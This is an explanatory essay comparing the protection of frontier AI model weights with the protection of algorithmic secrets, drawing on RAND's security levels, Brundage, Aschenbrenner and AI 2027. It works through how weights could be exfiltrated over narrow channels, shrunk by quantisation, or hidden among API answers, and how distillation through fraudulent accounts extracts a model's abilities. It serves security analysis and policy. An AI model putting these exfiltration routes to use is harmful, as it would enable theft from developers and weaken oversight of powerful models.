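# Short catch-up times and security spending at AI labs

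## What is being protected and what catch-up time measures

The few companies that train the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier AI labs. Each lab puts years of work and very large sums into its systems and would rather keep the results to itself. Competitors nevertheless tend to match a lab's best system within months, through their own research and, if the labs' complaints are right, by taking other labs' research. If a rival will catch up that soon anyway, which things are worth protecting depends on what a thief could take and what the catch-up time measures.

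### What a lab can lose

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large model has billions of them, which the lab stores as a file. The largest such files are terabytes in size, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. A thief who has the file needs only the model's architecture (the structure into which the numbers fit) and enough computing power to run the model, which costs far less than training it did. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the file itself. A leak cannot be undone, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

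Some labs release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. RAND saw no further value in securing copies of a model once it is public. A lab that guards its weights is therefore protecting its model's lead over the best open-weight model.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and know-how that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the sequel to the report on weights, calls them algorithmic insights. They include methods for training a model, improving it after training and running it more cheaply, but not the weights, raw datasets or anything already public. Some can be passed on in a sentence. One example, public for years now, is the finding that labs were building models too large for their training data, and could often get better results from the same computing power by training a smaller model on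 more text. Participants in the study's workshop thought an idea like the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, Dean (2025) treated the loss of one kilobyte a month of a lab's most useful recent material as a serious breach. A thief would have to move about two terabytes to steal the weights. Dean describes the gap as around a million times, but the ratio of his figures is about two billion. He also guessed that about 1,000 people at a leading lab had broad access to its methods and could probably reproduce them from memory.

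Other secrets are too long to pass on in conversation. A custom training pipeline, for example, may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Some secrets are revealed as soon as the product ships. Rivals could see that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, existed and performed well, and could start developing their own.

A stolen model file works at once, with no further research, while someone who steals a method can apply it to every later model if they have the chips, data and engineers to do so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. Someone who had obtained the technique before publication would have gained no model, but could have made any language model they trained much more usable.

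Model outputs are everything a model sends back to its users, including answers, code and worked reasoning. A lab cannot keep them secret, because it sells them. A competitor can buy them in bulk and use them for distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one without access to its weights. Labs do this legitimately with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission, drawing more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The attribution rests on Anthropic's own records and, in some cases, on corroboration from unnamed industry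 partners.

RAND listed distillation among 38 routes to a model's weights, treating imitating a model as a kind of theft. But the defences have little in common. Encryption and guards protect a file, while stopping bulk buyers requires a lab to check who its customers are and look for suspicious patterns in their queries.

### Five grades of attacker, two scales of security

RAND sorted attackers into five grades by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels, each by the grade of attacker that a lab at that level should be able to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the attacker grades and built a matching scale for secrets, which they call the insight security level (ISL). They call RAND's scale the weight security level (WSL).

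| WSL or ISL | Attacker the lab should withstand | Rough ceiling for one operation | Examples of what the ISL adds for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Intrusion detection |
| 2 | Professionals after an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, and the lab's own insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments with codewords; no personal devices for research |
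| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Separate encryption for each compartment; isolated networks |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Security-cleared staff; no remote work on secrets |

RAND says a system at any of the first four levels can "likely" thwart all or most of its attackers, but says only that a system at level 5, the highest, "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the operations in question.

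The measures for weights all rely on there being one large file to watch. At WSL2, a lab keeps the weights on servers and off laptops. At WSL3, staff can work with them only through software that makes copying hard, and at WSL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave. Both scales rest heavily on expert judgement about which measures stop which attackers. RAND interviewed 32 experts about weights. The workshop on secrets had 20 participants, mostly from security, and only one had expertise in AI research.

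A lab can choose different levels on the two scales. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that pursues WSL4 but stays at ISL2 because it judges its weights to be the likelier target. Such a lab aims to protect its weights from an ordinary state intelligence operation, but not its methods from a bribed researcher, since the ISL scale covers insiders only from level 3.

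Protecting insights without protecting weights is harder. Each insight level includes the measures of the corresponding weight level and adds more, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. A lab that reaches ISL4 has by definition also reached WSL4. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues try to establish only what protection against a given attacker would probably require. They take no position on which secrets a lab should protect, or whether it should protect them at all.

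### Catch-up time, and whose lead it is

Catch-up time is the number of months between one developer reaching a level of capability and a rival matching it. The same gap is the first developer's lead. The figure can depend on whether one uses completion dates or release dates. Suppose a lab finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a rival finishes an equal one in May and releases it in June. The catch-up time is two months by release date and four months by completion date.

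The amount of research a lab can do in a month of lead also depends on the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research runs with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of three, a four-month lead allows as much research as a year without AI help. A lab may not be able to use all of its lead as it likes. Its safety margin is the part it can use for safety work before a rival overtakes it.

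A country's lead is different from a lab's lead, and a country can lose much of its lead through theft from a lab that is not in front. Suppose one American lab reaches some level of capability in January, a second American lab in March and the first Chinese lab in September. The leading lab is two months ahead of its nearest competitor, and the United States is eight months ahead of China. If the Chinese lab steals the second American lab's weights in March, the American lead over China shrinks to two months, although the leading lab has lost nothing and is still two months ahead of its domestic rival.

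CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes both a gap between countries and a gap between companies. It cites researchers who see open-weight models narrowing the gap between China and the United States, and it reports Moonshot's statement that its Kimi K3 model still trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. Dean's April 2025 estimate of a lead of around six months was for the United States as a country.

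### Shelf life

Shelf life is how long a secret stays valuable, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it can end in two ways. Better methods may supersede the secret, so that it no longer matters to its owner or to a thief. Or another developer may discover it independently, so that it still works but no longer gives its owner an advantage. A tuning trick that suits only one model design might become obsolete along with that design before anyone else finds it. A broadly useful training method could stay useful for many generations of models, in which case rediscovery or a leak would end the owner's advantage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some secrets last only weeks and others years, but they offer no measurements.

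A stolen method can still be useful after the lab replaces it with a better one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that from 2012 to 2023 the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If a lab kept improving at that pace, a spy who copied all of its methods today and learned nothing afterwards would need roughly 2.8 times the lab's computing power to match it a year later.

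A secret's shelf life can also be longer than the catch-up time. A rival may match a lab's model by another route without finding the secret the lab relied on. The lab's lead is then gone, but the secret still has value, because the rival could add it to what it already knows.

### Observed lag and the lag under good security

Comparing the release dates of AI systems gives an observed lag, the number of months a rival took to match another lab's system. That lag already includes the effect of any leaks. If the rival hired away researchers who brought methods with them, bought outputs in bulk or stole documents, it caught up sooner than it would have on its own, but the release dates don't show whether any of this happened.

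Suppose a rival catches up with a lab in six months. If the rival did all the work itself, perfect security would not have lengthened the lag. If leaks saved it a year, the lag under good security would have been eighteen months. The difference between the observed lag and the lag under good security matters for the security budget, but nobody observes it directly. Even with good security, a rival can learn from the lab's published papers and products, so the lag under good security is not the same as the lag if the rival learned nothing.

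Anthropic argues that the difference is large. It says people wrongly treat the quick progress of Chinese labs as proof that American export controls on chips do not work, when that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic has an interest here, since it sells the models in question and has long supported the controls. It also gives no estimate in months, and there is no obvious way to convert the sixteen million exchanges the buyers took into time saved.

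The observed lag can also mislead in the other direction, because it reflects only the leaks that have already happened. If a rival has bought outputs and picked up ideas but has never obtained a weight file, a six-month lag is how long catching up takes without stolen weights. Stealing them would cut the lag to roughly the time needed to move the file and start running the model.

### Money and friction

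Security costs a lab money for guards, hardware, audits and staff, and it also slows research. This slowdown is the friction cost. At ISL3, for instance, a researcher who needs a result from another compartment has to wait for a colleague with access to prepare a summary with the sensitive parts removed.

Friction from security measures shortens a lab's lead. A lab that takes a month longer to reach the same capability loses a month to every rival that did not slow down. Dean expected this sort of consideration to keep American labs at WSL2 until 2026, since they would see more benefit in giving staff broad access to weights than in restricting it. The friction may differ between weights and secrets. RAND noted that most uses of weights do not require free access to the full file, so a lab can restrict the file while staff keep using the model. Controls on secrets affect conversations, documents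 and travel, which researchers rely on for much of their work.

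## The case for protecting model weights first

Because of this difference in friction, some people conclude that labs should put most of their security effort into protecting weights. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, argued for this in early 2025 in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*.

### A narrower target

The essay half-jokingly calls someone a "security doomer" if they think labs cannot protect AI systems from a capable state, or that trying would slow research too much to be worth it. Brundage accepts much of what such people say. Attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government's personnel office, and Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though Iran had taken great care to secure it. Brundage also wrote that no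 company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models, so a lab could not accept a measure that slowed its research by, say, half. A lab also could not require security clearances for everyone, since many of its essential staff are not American citizens.

He proposes that labs protect less, but protect it better. He suspects that guarding a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because a researcher can carry a secret in their head and pass it on in a sentence or two. By contrast, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, and almost nobody, including the lab's own researchers, needs to handle the file to use the model. He also thinks a method is useful only because someone with enough chips can use it to make better weights or get more out of the weights they have, and governments can control chips more easily than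 ideas. He thinks some secrets are probably worth guarding for a while, but if companies and governments make one large joint investment in AI security, he would put it into protecting weights.

In Brundage's sketch of success, no weight file leaves a data centre until several people have approved it. Software and hardware at both ends of every cable let through only certain kinds of data. Guards watch anyone who goes near the chips, and well-funded testers keep trying to break in. The lab can tighten or loosen these controls depending on how sensitive a model is. Brundage compares weights to the private keys of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. Much online commerce depends on those keys, but hardly anyone ever handles them.

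He also offers a demanding standard for success: stealing a model should cost much more than recreating it. A lab at WSL4 can expect to stop thefts that cost up to about $10 million. If a model cost $1 billion to train, a state could spend $500 million on stealing it, fifty times that limit, and still pay half the cost of making its own. Only WSL5, where the limit is $1 billion, comes close to meeting the standard for such a model.

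### What the size of the file makes possible

Dean counts a lab's weights as secure against a class of attacker if the lab has a 95% chance of stopping those attackers from taking the file within two months. He counts its secrets as secure if it has a 95% chance of losing no more than one of the month's ten most useful kilobytes. A kilobyte is about 170 words, which a person could read out over the phone in little more than a minute.

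His figure for weights, two terabytes a month, works out to about six megabits per second, day and night, or roughly one high-definition video stream. An ordinary home connection could carry that. The weights can therefore be stolen despite their size, but the size gives the lab something to look for, and a way to slow the thief down if the lab controls every connection out of the building.

In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals the leading American lab's best model in early 2027, and the lab responds by closing many of the high-bandwidth connections out of its data centres. The lab's next model is a file of about ten terabytes, and AI 2027 estimates that a similar theft would now take more than three months. That estimate requires the thief's connection to carry no more than about ten megabits per second. AI 2027 also assumes that closing the connections barely slows the lab's research.

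Ordinary traffic makes theft harder to detect. If a typical answer takes up four kilobytes, a two-terabyte weights file is as large as 500 million answers. A service that sends 100 million answers a day sends that much data every five days, so a thief who could disguise pieces of the file as answers would be hard to catch by counting bytes. Brundage suggests allowing only approved kinds of query and response, up to a daily volume limit, and carefully reviewing anything that does not fit the pattern.

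The size of a secret also affects how easily an insider can leak it. Dean expected about 2,000 people at a leading American lab to have access to its recent secrets through 2026, and guessed that around 1% of them, or about 20 people, would be leaking to a foreign government that year. His starting point for this guess was 0.5%, based on the rate of spies in the Manhattan Project. Any one of the 20 could pass on a kilobyte. He thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough. Even if the lab cut access to 200 people under close scrutiny, he thought at least one spy would probably remain.

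Requiring several people to approve a transfer makes the weights harder to steal. If three people must approve and 1% of staff are compromised, the chance that three people picked at random are all compromised is one in a million. The real chance of theft would be higher, because an intelligence service would choose whom to recruit and might find a way around the approvals. Still, it would have to recruit particular people or break into particular machines.

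### Smaller files and purchased answers

The size argument gets weaker as files shrink. Dean himself expected the leading models to grow through early 2027 and then get smaller, as better methods produced the same performance from fewer parameters. A thief can also shrink a file by storing each number less precisely. Using 4 bits per number instead of 16 turns two terabytes into half a terabyte, usually with some loss of quality. Over the same six-megabit channel, a theft that took a month would take about a week. If the model also had a fifth as many parameters, the file would be 100 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a phone, and the theft would take a day and a half. To keep the same protection, the lab would have to cut the outgoing channel to a twentieth of its former capacity.

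A rival may also not need the whole weights file. Labs first train a base model on an enormous quantity of text (pretraining), then improve it with further training, increasingly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. A rival with a good base model of its own can use distillation, or training on another model's outputs, to copy much of what the second stage added. Anthropic said Chinese labs had drawn 16 million exchanges from its models. At four kilobytes each, those would come to 64 gigabytes, about 3% of a two-terabyte weights file, and they went out over the connections that Anthropic keeps open for its customers.

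How much protecting the weights helps depends on where a model's ability comes from. If most of it comes from pretraining a very large base model, a rival still needs the weights or its own training run on the same scale. But a rival could get a good part of the value of a model that owes most of its ability to reinforcement learning by buying its answers and training on them, which limits on file transfers would not prevent.

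Brundage thought people overstated the effect of distillation. He had seen no conclusive proof that the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its R1 model partly on the outputs of OpenAI's o1, and he noted that even if it had, R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. He also expected that in some cases the base model would matter so much that a thief would still want the weights. The R1 comparison is weak evidence, since a model can do worse than the best one and still owe much of its quality to that model's outputs. But distillation gives little reason to protect secrets before weights, because competitors can train on the outputs a lab sells even if it keeps its methods perfectly secret.

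### Who needs to touch the weights

Protecting weights costs little only if Brundage is right that few people need the file. Dean assumed that at the end of 2024 around 1,000 employees at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic could interact with model weights in their daily research. Both could be right, because labs gave many people access for convenience, and most of those people might have managed without it.

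The labs' commercial services suggest that most of their staff could work without a copy of the model weights. Customers can send a model questions and sometimes fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) without ever receiving the weights. A lab could give most of its staff a similar service with more features. This would limit some researchers more than others, since studying a model's internal workings or changing its design takes closer access than asking it questions.

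The technology for protecting weights was not ready when Brundage wrote. Some of the services that labs sell had design flaws that let outsiders steal parts of the model, though he thought engineers could fix this. He put more weight on confidential computing, hardware features that keep data encrypted even while a chip processes it. By all the accounts he had heard, the available version did not scale to production-size models, and nobody had tested it enough to trust it against serious attackers. He wanted governments and philanthropists to pay for that work, and for publicly documented designs of secure services that every lab could adapt. He compared this to countries with better nuclear safeguards helping others secure their weapons, because almost nobody gains from an unsecured weapon.

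Stronger protection for weights also disrupts research more than limits on outgoing data do. In December 2026, Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the labs' security, told the Financial Times that reaching the higher levels would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and limiting employee access. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that such steps could also slow the development and improvement of models. Weights may still cost less to protect than secrets at every level, but protecting either is expensive at the top of RAND's scale.

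### Short lags reduce the value of stolen weights too

Brundage uses the small gap between labs to explain why they can't risk slowing down. People who treat short catch-up times as a reason to protect weights first have to add their own claim that a short lag limits the value of a stolen secret. They reason that if a rival will match a lab's model in six months anyway, a stolen secret can bring that date forward by six months at most, so the lab should not spend much to prevent the theft.

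But the same reasoning applies to a stolen model, because a rival six months behind would have had one just as good six months later. The gain also shrinks by the time the theft takes. If a rival's catch-up time is L months, and it needs T months after the lab finishes a model to steal the file and get it running, the theft puts it L − T months ahead of where it would have been. With a catch-up time of eight months and a theft that takes two, the rival gains six months. With a catch-up time of three months, the same theft gains it one. If the theft takes longer than catching up, the rival has its own model before the stolen one arrives.

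AI 2027 follows much the same reasoning. It treats whether China would also steal the American lab's later models as a toss-up. It settles on a single theft partly because the lab and the US government could quickly make another one slower and more expensive, and partly because China, once it had the first model, trailed by only two or three months for the rest of 2027. A second theft would have gained it too little to be worthwhile. The first was worth more because Dean put China about six months behind until then. This judgement was made for a fictional scenario and is not direct evidence of how a real intelligence service would decide. A service might want the weights for reasons other than catching up, or might not know how far behind its own country's labs are.

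A short lag is therefore a reason to spend less on protecting both weights and secrets. If anything, it weakens the case for protecting weights first, because a thief can still apply a stolen method to later models after a stolen model is out of date.

Short catch-up times make security measures that only delay weight theft more useful. If the nearest thief is three months behind, stolen weights won't help it catch up once three months have passed since the lab finished the model. Limits on outgoing data might delay the theft that long, whereas a lab whose nearest thief is a year behind has to hold out for a year. But the limits work only if the intruder has no faster way to get the weights out. An intruder with a fast hidden channel already in place when the model is finished could have a copy within hours or days.

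### The computing power inside the weights

A thief who steals a model's weights, unlike one who steals only the methods, doesn't have to train the model. How much time this saves depends on how many chips the thief has. Suppose a leading lab trains a model on 100,000 chips for three months, and its rivals' own methods need twice as much computing power to reach the same level. The table shows how long training alone would take two rivals.

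| What the rival steals | Rival with 100,000 chips | Rival with 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | 30 months |
| The lab's methods | 3 months | 15 months |
| The lab's weights | Almost none | Almost none |

Stealing a lab's weights saves a rival with plenty of chips three months more than stealing its methods would, and saves a rival short of chips fifteen months more. This is the strongest reason to protect weights before methods. It still holds when the leading labs are only a short time apart, because a thief who is short of chips may be much further behind than the lab's nearest competitor.

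The case for protecting weights first is weaker, however, if rivals catch up quickly. A rival that needed 30 months for training would not match the leaders within months. A rival that does match them that quickly has found the chips it needs, cheaper methods, or help from other labs' models, so the computing power that stolen weights would save is worth less to it. The argument therefore applies best to countries and groups that are not close behind.

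Brundage expected the American lead over China to grow, provided the US government kept its export controls on chips. Some people had dismissed weight security because DeepSeek had supposedly replicated o1 for a few million dollars. He replied that DeepSeek's real total was far higher, that GPT-4.5 had certainly cost much more, and that it would be much more capable than DeepSeek's current models once OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to it at scale. He expected DeepSeek eventually to spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on training, but American companies to be further ahead by then. If open-weight models are narrowing that lead, as the researchers cited by CBS News think, the computing power that went into American weights is worth less to China's leading labs than he expected.

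A thief also needs chips to use the weights. Brundage points out that most AI computing hardware is used to run models rather than train them. A country with few chips could run a stolen model for a small number of people, or use it for a few important problems, such as speeding up its own AI research, but it could not offer the model to millions of customers.

For a criminal group that could never train a leading model, the catch-up time is the wait until somebody releases an equally good open-weight model. If open-weight developers stay a few months behind, a theft gains the group a few months. During that time it could run the stolen model without the safeguards that the developer applies to the commercial version, as Protothema, a Greek news site, notes in its account of the Financial Times report. After that, the group can do much the same with the open-weight model.

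Some of the harm from stolen weights does not depend on how quickly rivals catch up. Brundage mentions models trained on very sensitive data and models that perform very sensitive tasks. A rival's equally capable model would not contain the same data, so guarding those weights makes sense regardless. Other uses of stolen weights take so little time that a lead of a few weeks is enough. The US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened some forms of encryption, though US authorities said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Foreign agencies may already be storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and an agency that stole a capable enough model would need the model only until it had read the messages. If the discovery is mathematical, though, the agency might do better to steal the paper that describes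 it, and preventing that means protecting secrets rather than weights.

### Where the labs stand

The labs do not meet Brundage's standard. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Its report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify it, according to the Reuters summary in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Rosen said, in a remark Gupta quotes, that "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3," and she called level 3 well below what a lab needs against a country such as China.

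Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disputed the rating in the replies Protothema reported. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security that required government and industry to cooperate. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. In a risk report that August, according to Gupta, Anthropic had already acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. It added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the level required.

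The rating is close to what Dean forecast. He put OpenAI and Anthropic at WSL2 in December 2024, with Google perhaps at WSL3, and expected American labs to start restricting high-bandwidth connections in 2026 as their models became more useful for AI research. He described that restriction as the main challenge in reaching WSL3. Just below WSL3, insiders may still be able to get the weights out, and even at WSL3 an ordinary operation by a state intelligence agency probably could. For a state with the skills, such an operation costs far less than training one of the most powerful models, which takes billions of dollars.

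Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency and was later a deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen said they would also need help from the government, including classified threat assessments and expertise. Both comments fit Brundage's complaint that a company competing on speed has little reason to pay for this security by itself.

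None of these accounts reports a theft, and no lab or government appears to have publicly confirmed that a foreign state has stolen a leading model's weights. RAND counted leaks from Meta and Mistral, but those are not known to have been state operations. The lack of confirmation is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a state that had the weights would want to keep that secret. Brundage also observes that a company might be hacked without the public ever finding out, and so suffer no financial or reputational harm.

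## The case for protecting algorithmic secrets first

Brundage values methods mainly because someone can use them to make better weights. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that methods lead to weights but reached the opposite conclusion about what to protect first. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the future of AI, he argued that labs discover the important methods years before they train the models that use them, so the methods need strong protection years before the weights do.

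### Breakthroughs come before the models

Aschenbrenner thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, might arrive by about 2027. Its weights would be enormously valuable, but they did not exist in 2024. He thought stealing the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 model would do little for China without the methods used to produce them.

He thought the methods for building AGI were already taking shape. Labs were running short of text to train on, a limit he called the data wall, and were trying to get past it with reinforcement learning and model-generated data. He expected this work to produce something as important as the original idea of the large language model. Without the new methods, a country would be stuck however many chips it had, but if it stole them, it could use them in every later training run.

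He still wanted labs to start work on securing weights at once, because the new hardware and data-centre designs would take years. He most feared the theft of weights from a model that could do AI research by itself, which would let a country far behind start automating its own research immediately. On his timetable, then, algorithmic secrets stop being the clear priority at about the time such models arrive.

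Aschenbrenner estimated that keeping algorithmic secrets could help the United States as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He assumed that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 every year, and that American labs would be years ahead if nothing leaked. The table applies this rate of improvement to leads of different lengths.

| How far behind a rival's methods are | Computing power the rival needs to compensate |
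|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times the lab's |
| 6 months | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 times |
| 2 years | 10 times |
| 4 years | 100 times |

Aschenbrenner's range therefore requires a lead in methods of two to four years. He thought export controls might triple Chinese labs' computing costs, which is about what a one-year lead in methods would do. If Chinese labs are only six months behind on methods, secrecy hurts them less than the export controls do. The table leaves out any breakthrough that extra chips cannot replace, and he thought the way past the data wall would be such a breakthrough.

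He also attributed the small gaps between labs to open publication. Until a year or two before he wrote, labs published most of their methods, so anyone with enough money and chips could build a good model. He expected the leaders to pull away now that they had stopped publishing, unless their secrets leaked. So a short catch-up time today could mean either that rivals find the methods themselves, in which case secrecy gains a lab little, or that the methods are leaking, in which case secrecy could gain it a lot.

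### The forecast of leaks

In mid-2024 Aschenbrenner forecast that American labs would develop the key breakthroughs for AGI within 12 to 24 months and promptly leak them to the Chinese government. That period ended in mid-2026, but the forecast is hard to check. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. He appears to be the engineer whose arrest Aschenbrenner had cited, and who took the material in 2022 and 2023. The conviction supports Aschenbrenner's complaint about lax security, but it doesn't test his forecast.

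The indictment in that case describes how the engineer pasted code into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. A researcher who takes a job at a foreign lab would leave even less evidence, because they can carry the methods in memory. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed almost everyone named on Google's paper about its Gemini model to offer them senior jobs.

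Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also suspected that secrets were leaking. In March 2025 he said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that there were "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure people were trying to steal them and said "they may be succeeding". He gave no example, and he was asking the US government for more help in defending companies like his.

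The price is plausible, because if a few lines of code make a training run 10% cheaper, they save $100 million on a $1 billion run, and Amodei said labs were reaching that scale. But he also said that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company able to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as the American labs, and he did not attribute this to theft. A rival that can find such improvements itself gains less by stealing them.

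One breakthrough of the kind Aschenbrenner described reached China quickly. Amodei said that reasoning models, which OpenAI had introduced within the previous six months, had eased the shortage of training data. DeepSeek had already published a paper in January 2025 on R1, a reasoning model it had trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's product had shown rivals that the approach worked, so DeepSeek's speed is not evidence of a leak. The details that make one lab's reasoning models better than another's may still be secret.

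Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was downloading all American AI research and code every night. If Andreessen was right, Chinese labs had every American method and were still behind, so they must have lacked something else.

### A method serves more than one model

A stolen method can improve every later model the thief trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this benefit a "generative advantage". The thief can also adapt the method to their own chips and data.

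Suppose a rival spends $1 billion on a training run this year, $2 billion next year and $4 billion the year after. If it steals a method that makes each run as good as one costing twice as much, the method is worth $1 billion to the rival this year and $7 billion over the three years. If it instead steals the weights of a model that it would have had to spend $2 billion to match, the weights are worth $2 billion once.

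By the second run, the stolen method has been worth $3 billion to the rival, more than the weights. But if the rival would have discovered the method itself before that run, stealing it gained the rival only $1 billion, less than stealing the weights would have. The generative advantage therefore depends on the secret lasting longer than the time between models.

Their example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, shows that a thief also needs a capable language model. People compare a model's answers, the lab trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and then trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers including Amodei published the core technique in 2017, after testing it on video games and simulated robots. A spy who stole it in 2016 would have had little use for it, because nobody had a language model that could hold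 a useful conversation.

In 2022, OpenAI described how to use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make language models follow instructions. If it had kept that work secret and a rival with a large language model had stolen it, the rival could have made its model far more useful at little cost, then used the same method on later models. But it would still have needed chips to train those models, people to compare their answers, and engineers who could make the training work.

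Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that the value of any stolen recipe depends on this condition, and the history of the technique fits this. The 2017 paper was public, but ChatGPT didn't make the approach famous until more than five years later.

A thief without these resources could still sell the method to someone who has them. Some methods need very little computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out those that improve a model after its main training or while it is running, since a small team can apply them to an open-weight model.

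Proponents cite DeepSeek as an example of better methods making up for fewer chips. Public reports suggested that its V3 and R1 models were competitive with leading American models on several benchmarks, with about a tenth of the computing power used in training. However, the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported covered only V3's final training run, and analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. It had plenty of chips and skilled engineers, so it could have made good use of a stolen method.

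A rival that catches up within months has shown that it has the chips, data and people to use a stolen method. Stolen weights, by contrast, help most when the thief is short of chips. So a lab that mainly worries about its nearest competitors has more reason to guard its methods than one that mainly worries about criminal groups, even though those competitors would also rediscover the methods sooner.

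### One theft and a steady source

A short lag limits what a rival can gain from any single theft. But a spy who works at the lab, or a hacker with lasting access to its messages, can steal new secrets every month.

Suppose a rival normally learns each of the leading lab's methods six months after the lab does, through its own research or from published work. In one case, the rival steals all the lab's current methods once. In another, it has a source who reports everything new at the end of each month.

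| Time since the first theft | Lag in methods without theft | Lag after a single theft | Lag with a monthly source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 6 months | None | None |
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months | Up to 1 month |
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | Up to 1 month |
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | Up to 1 month |

After six months, the benefit of the single theft is gone, while the rival with a source is still no more than a month behind. At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, cutting the lag from six months to one is like having about 1.6 times as many chips, for as long as the source stays in place. If the rival would otherwise have been eighteen months behind, the source would be like having about five times as many chips. The example may understate the benefit of a single theft, because it assumes that the rival's researchers only follow the leading lab. If they could build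 on the stolen methods and make new discoveries, the benefit would last longer.

Dean builds continuing access into his definition of security for secrets by covering only the ten most useful kilobytes of the past month. An attacker who copied only the lab's older archives would not have breached security by this definition. A source who passed on one kilobyte a month would hand over 12 kilobytes in a year, or about four pages of text. The definition does not measure how much those pages would speed up a rival, which would depend on which kilobytes leaked and whether they made sense without the rest.

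In the AI 2027 scenario, Dean has one Chinese spy keep access to the leading American lab's secrets until August 2027. The spy still has access after the lab cuts the number of people who can see recent secrets from about 2,000 to 200, and loses it only when the lab cuts the number again to around 100. AI is speeding up research throughout this period, so the spy's report each month would contain more than the one before. This is a guess about a fictional lab, but it shows how one person could keep supplying secrets even after the lab cut access tenfold.

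The damage a spy does depends on how long the stolen secrets stay valuable. If they stay valuable for years, the first report does most of the damage and catching the spy later does little good, but if they go out of date in months, catching the spy early limits the lab's losses. A lab whose secrets expire quickly should therefore put more of its effort into detecting leaks and cutting off access, and less into guarding old documents.

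### Which secrets last

Many of the ideas that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list as examples have stayed useful for years. The transformer dates from 2017 and Adam, a standard procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training, from 2014. Labs still use both or close variants of them. But their inventors published them, so nobody knows how long rivals would have taken to find them independently. They are also on the list because they succeeded, and the list omits the many ideas that researchers dropped after a year.

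A broadly useful idea can stay useful for a decade without staying secret for long. Several labs are usually working on the same problem, and another may find the same answer. Customers may also be able to spot the idea in the finished product.

Large recipes are probably harder to rediscover in full. A training pipeline contains thousands of small choices, and a rival would have to test many of them to arrive at the same combination. However, a recipe could stay secret for years without giving its owner much of an advantage, because a different combination might work as well, and settings that suit one lab's chips and model design may not help anyone else.

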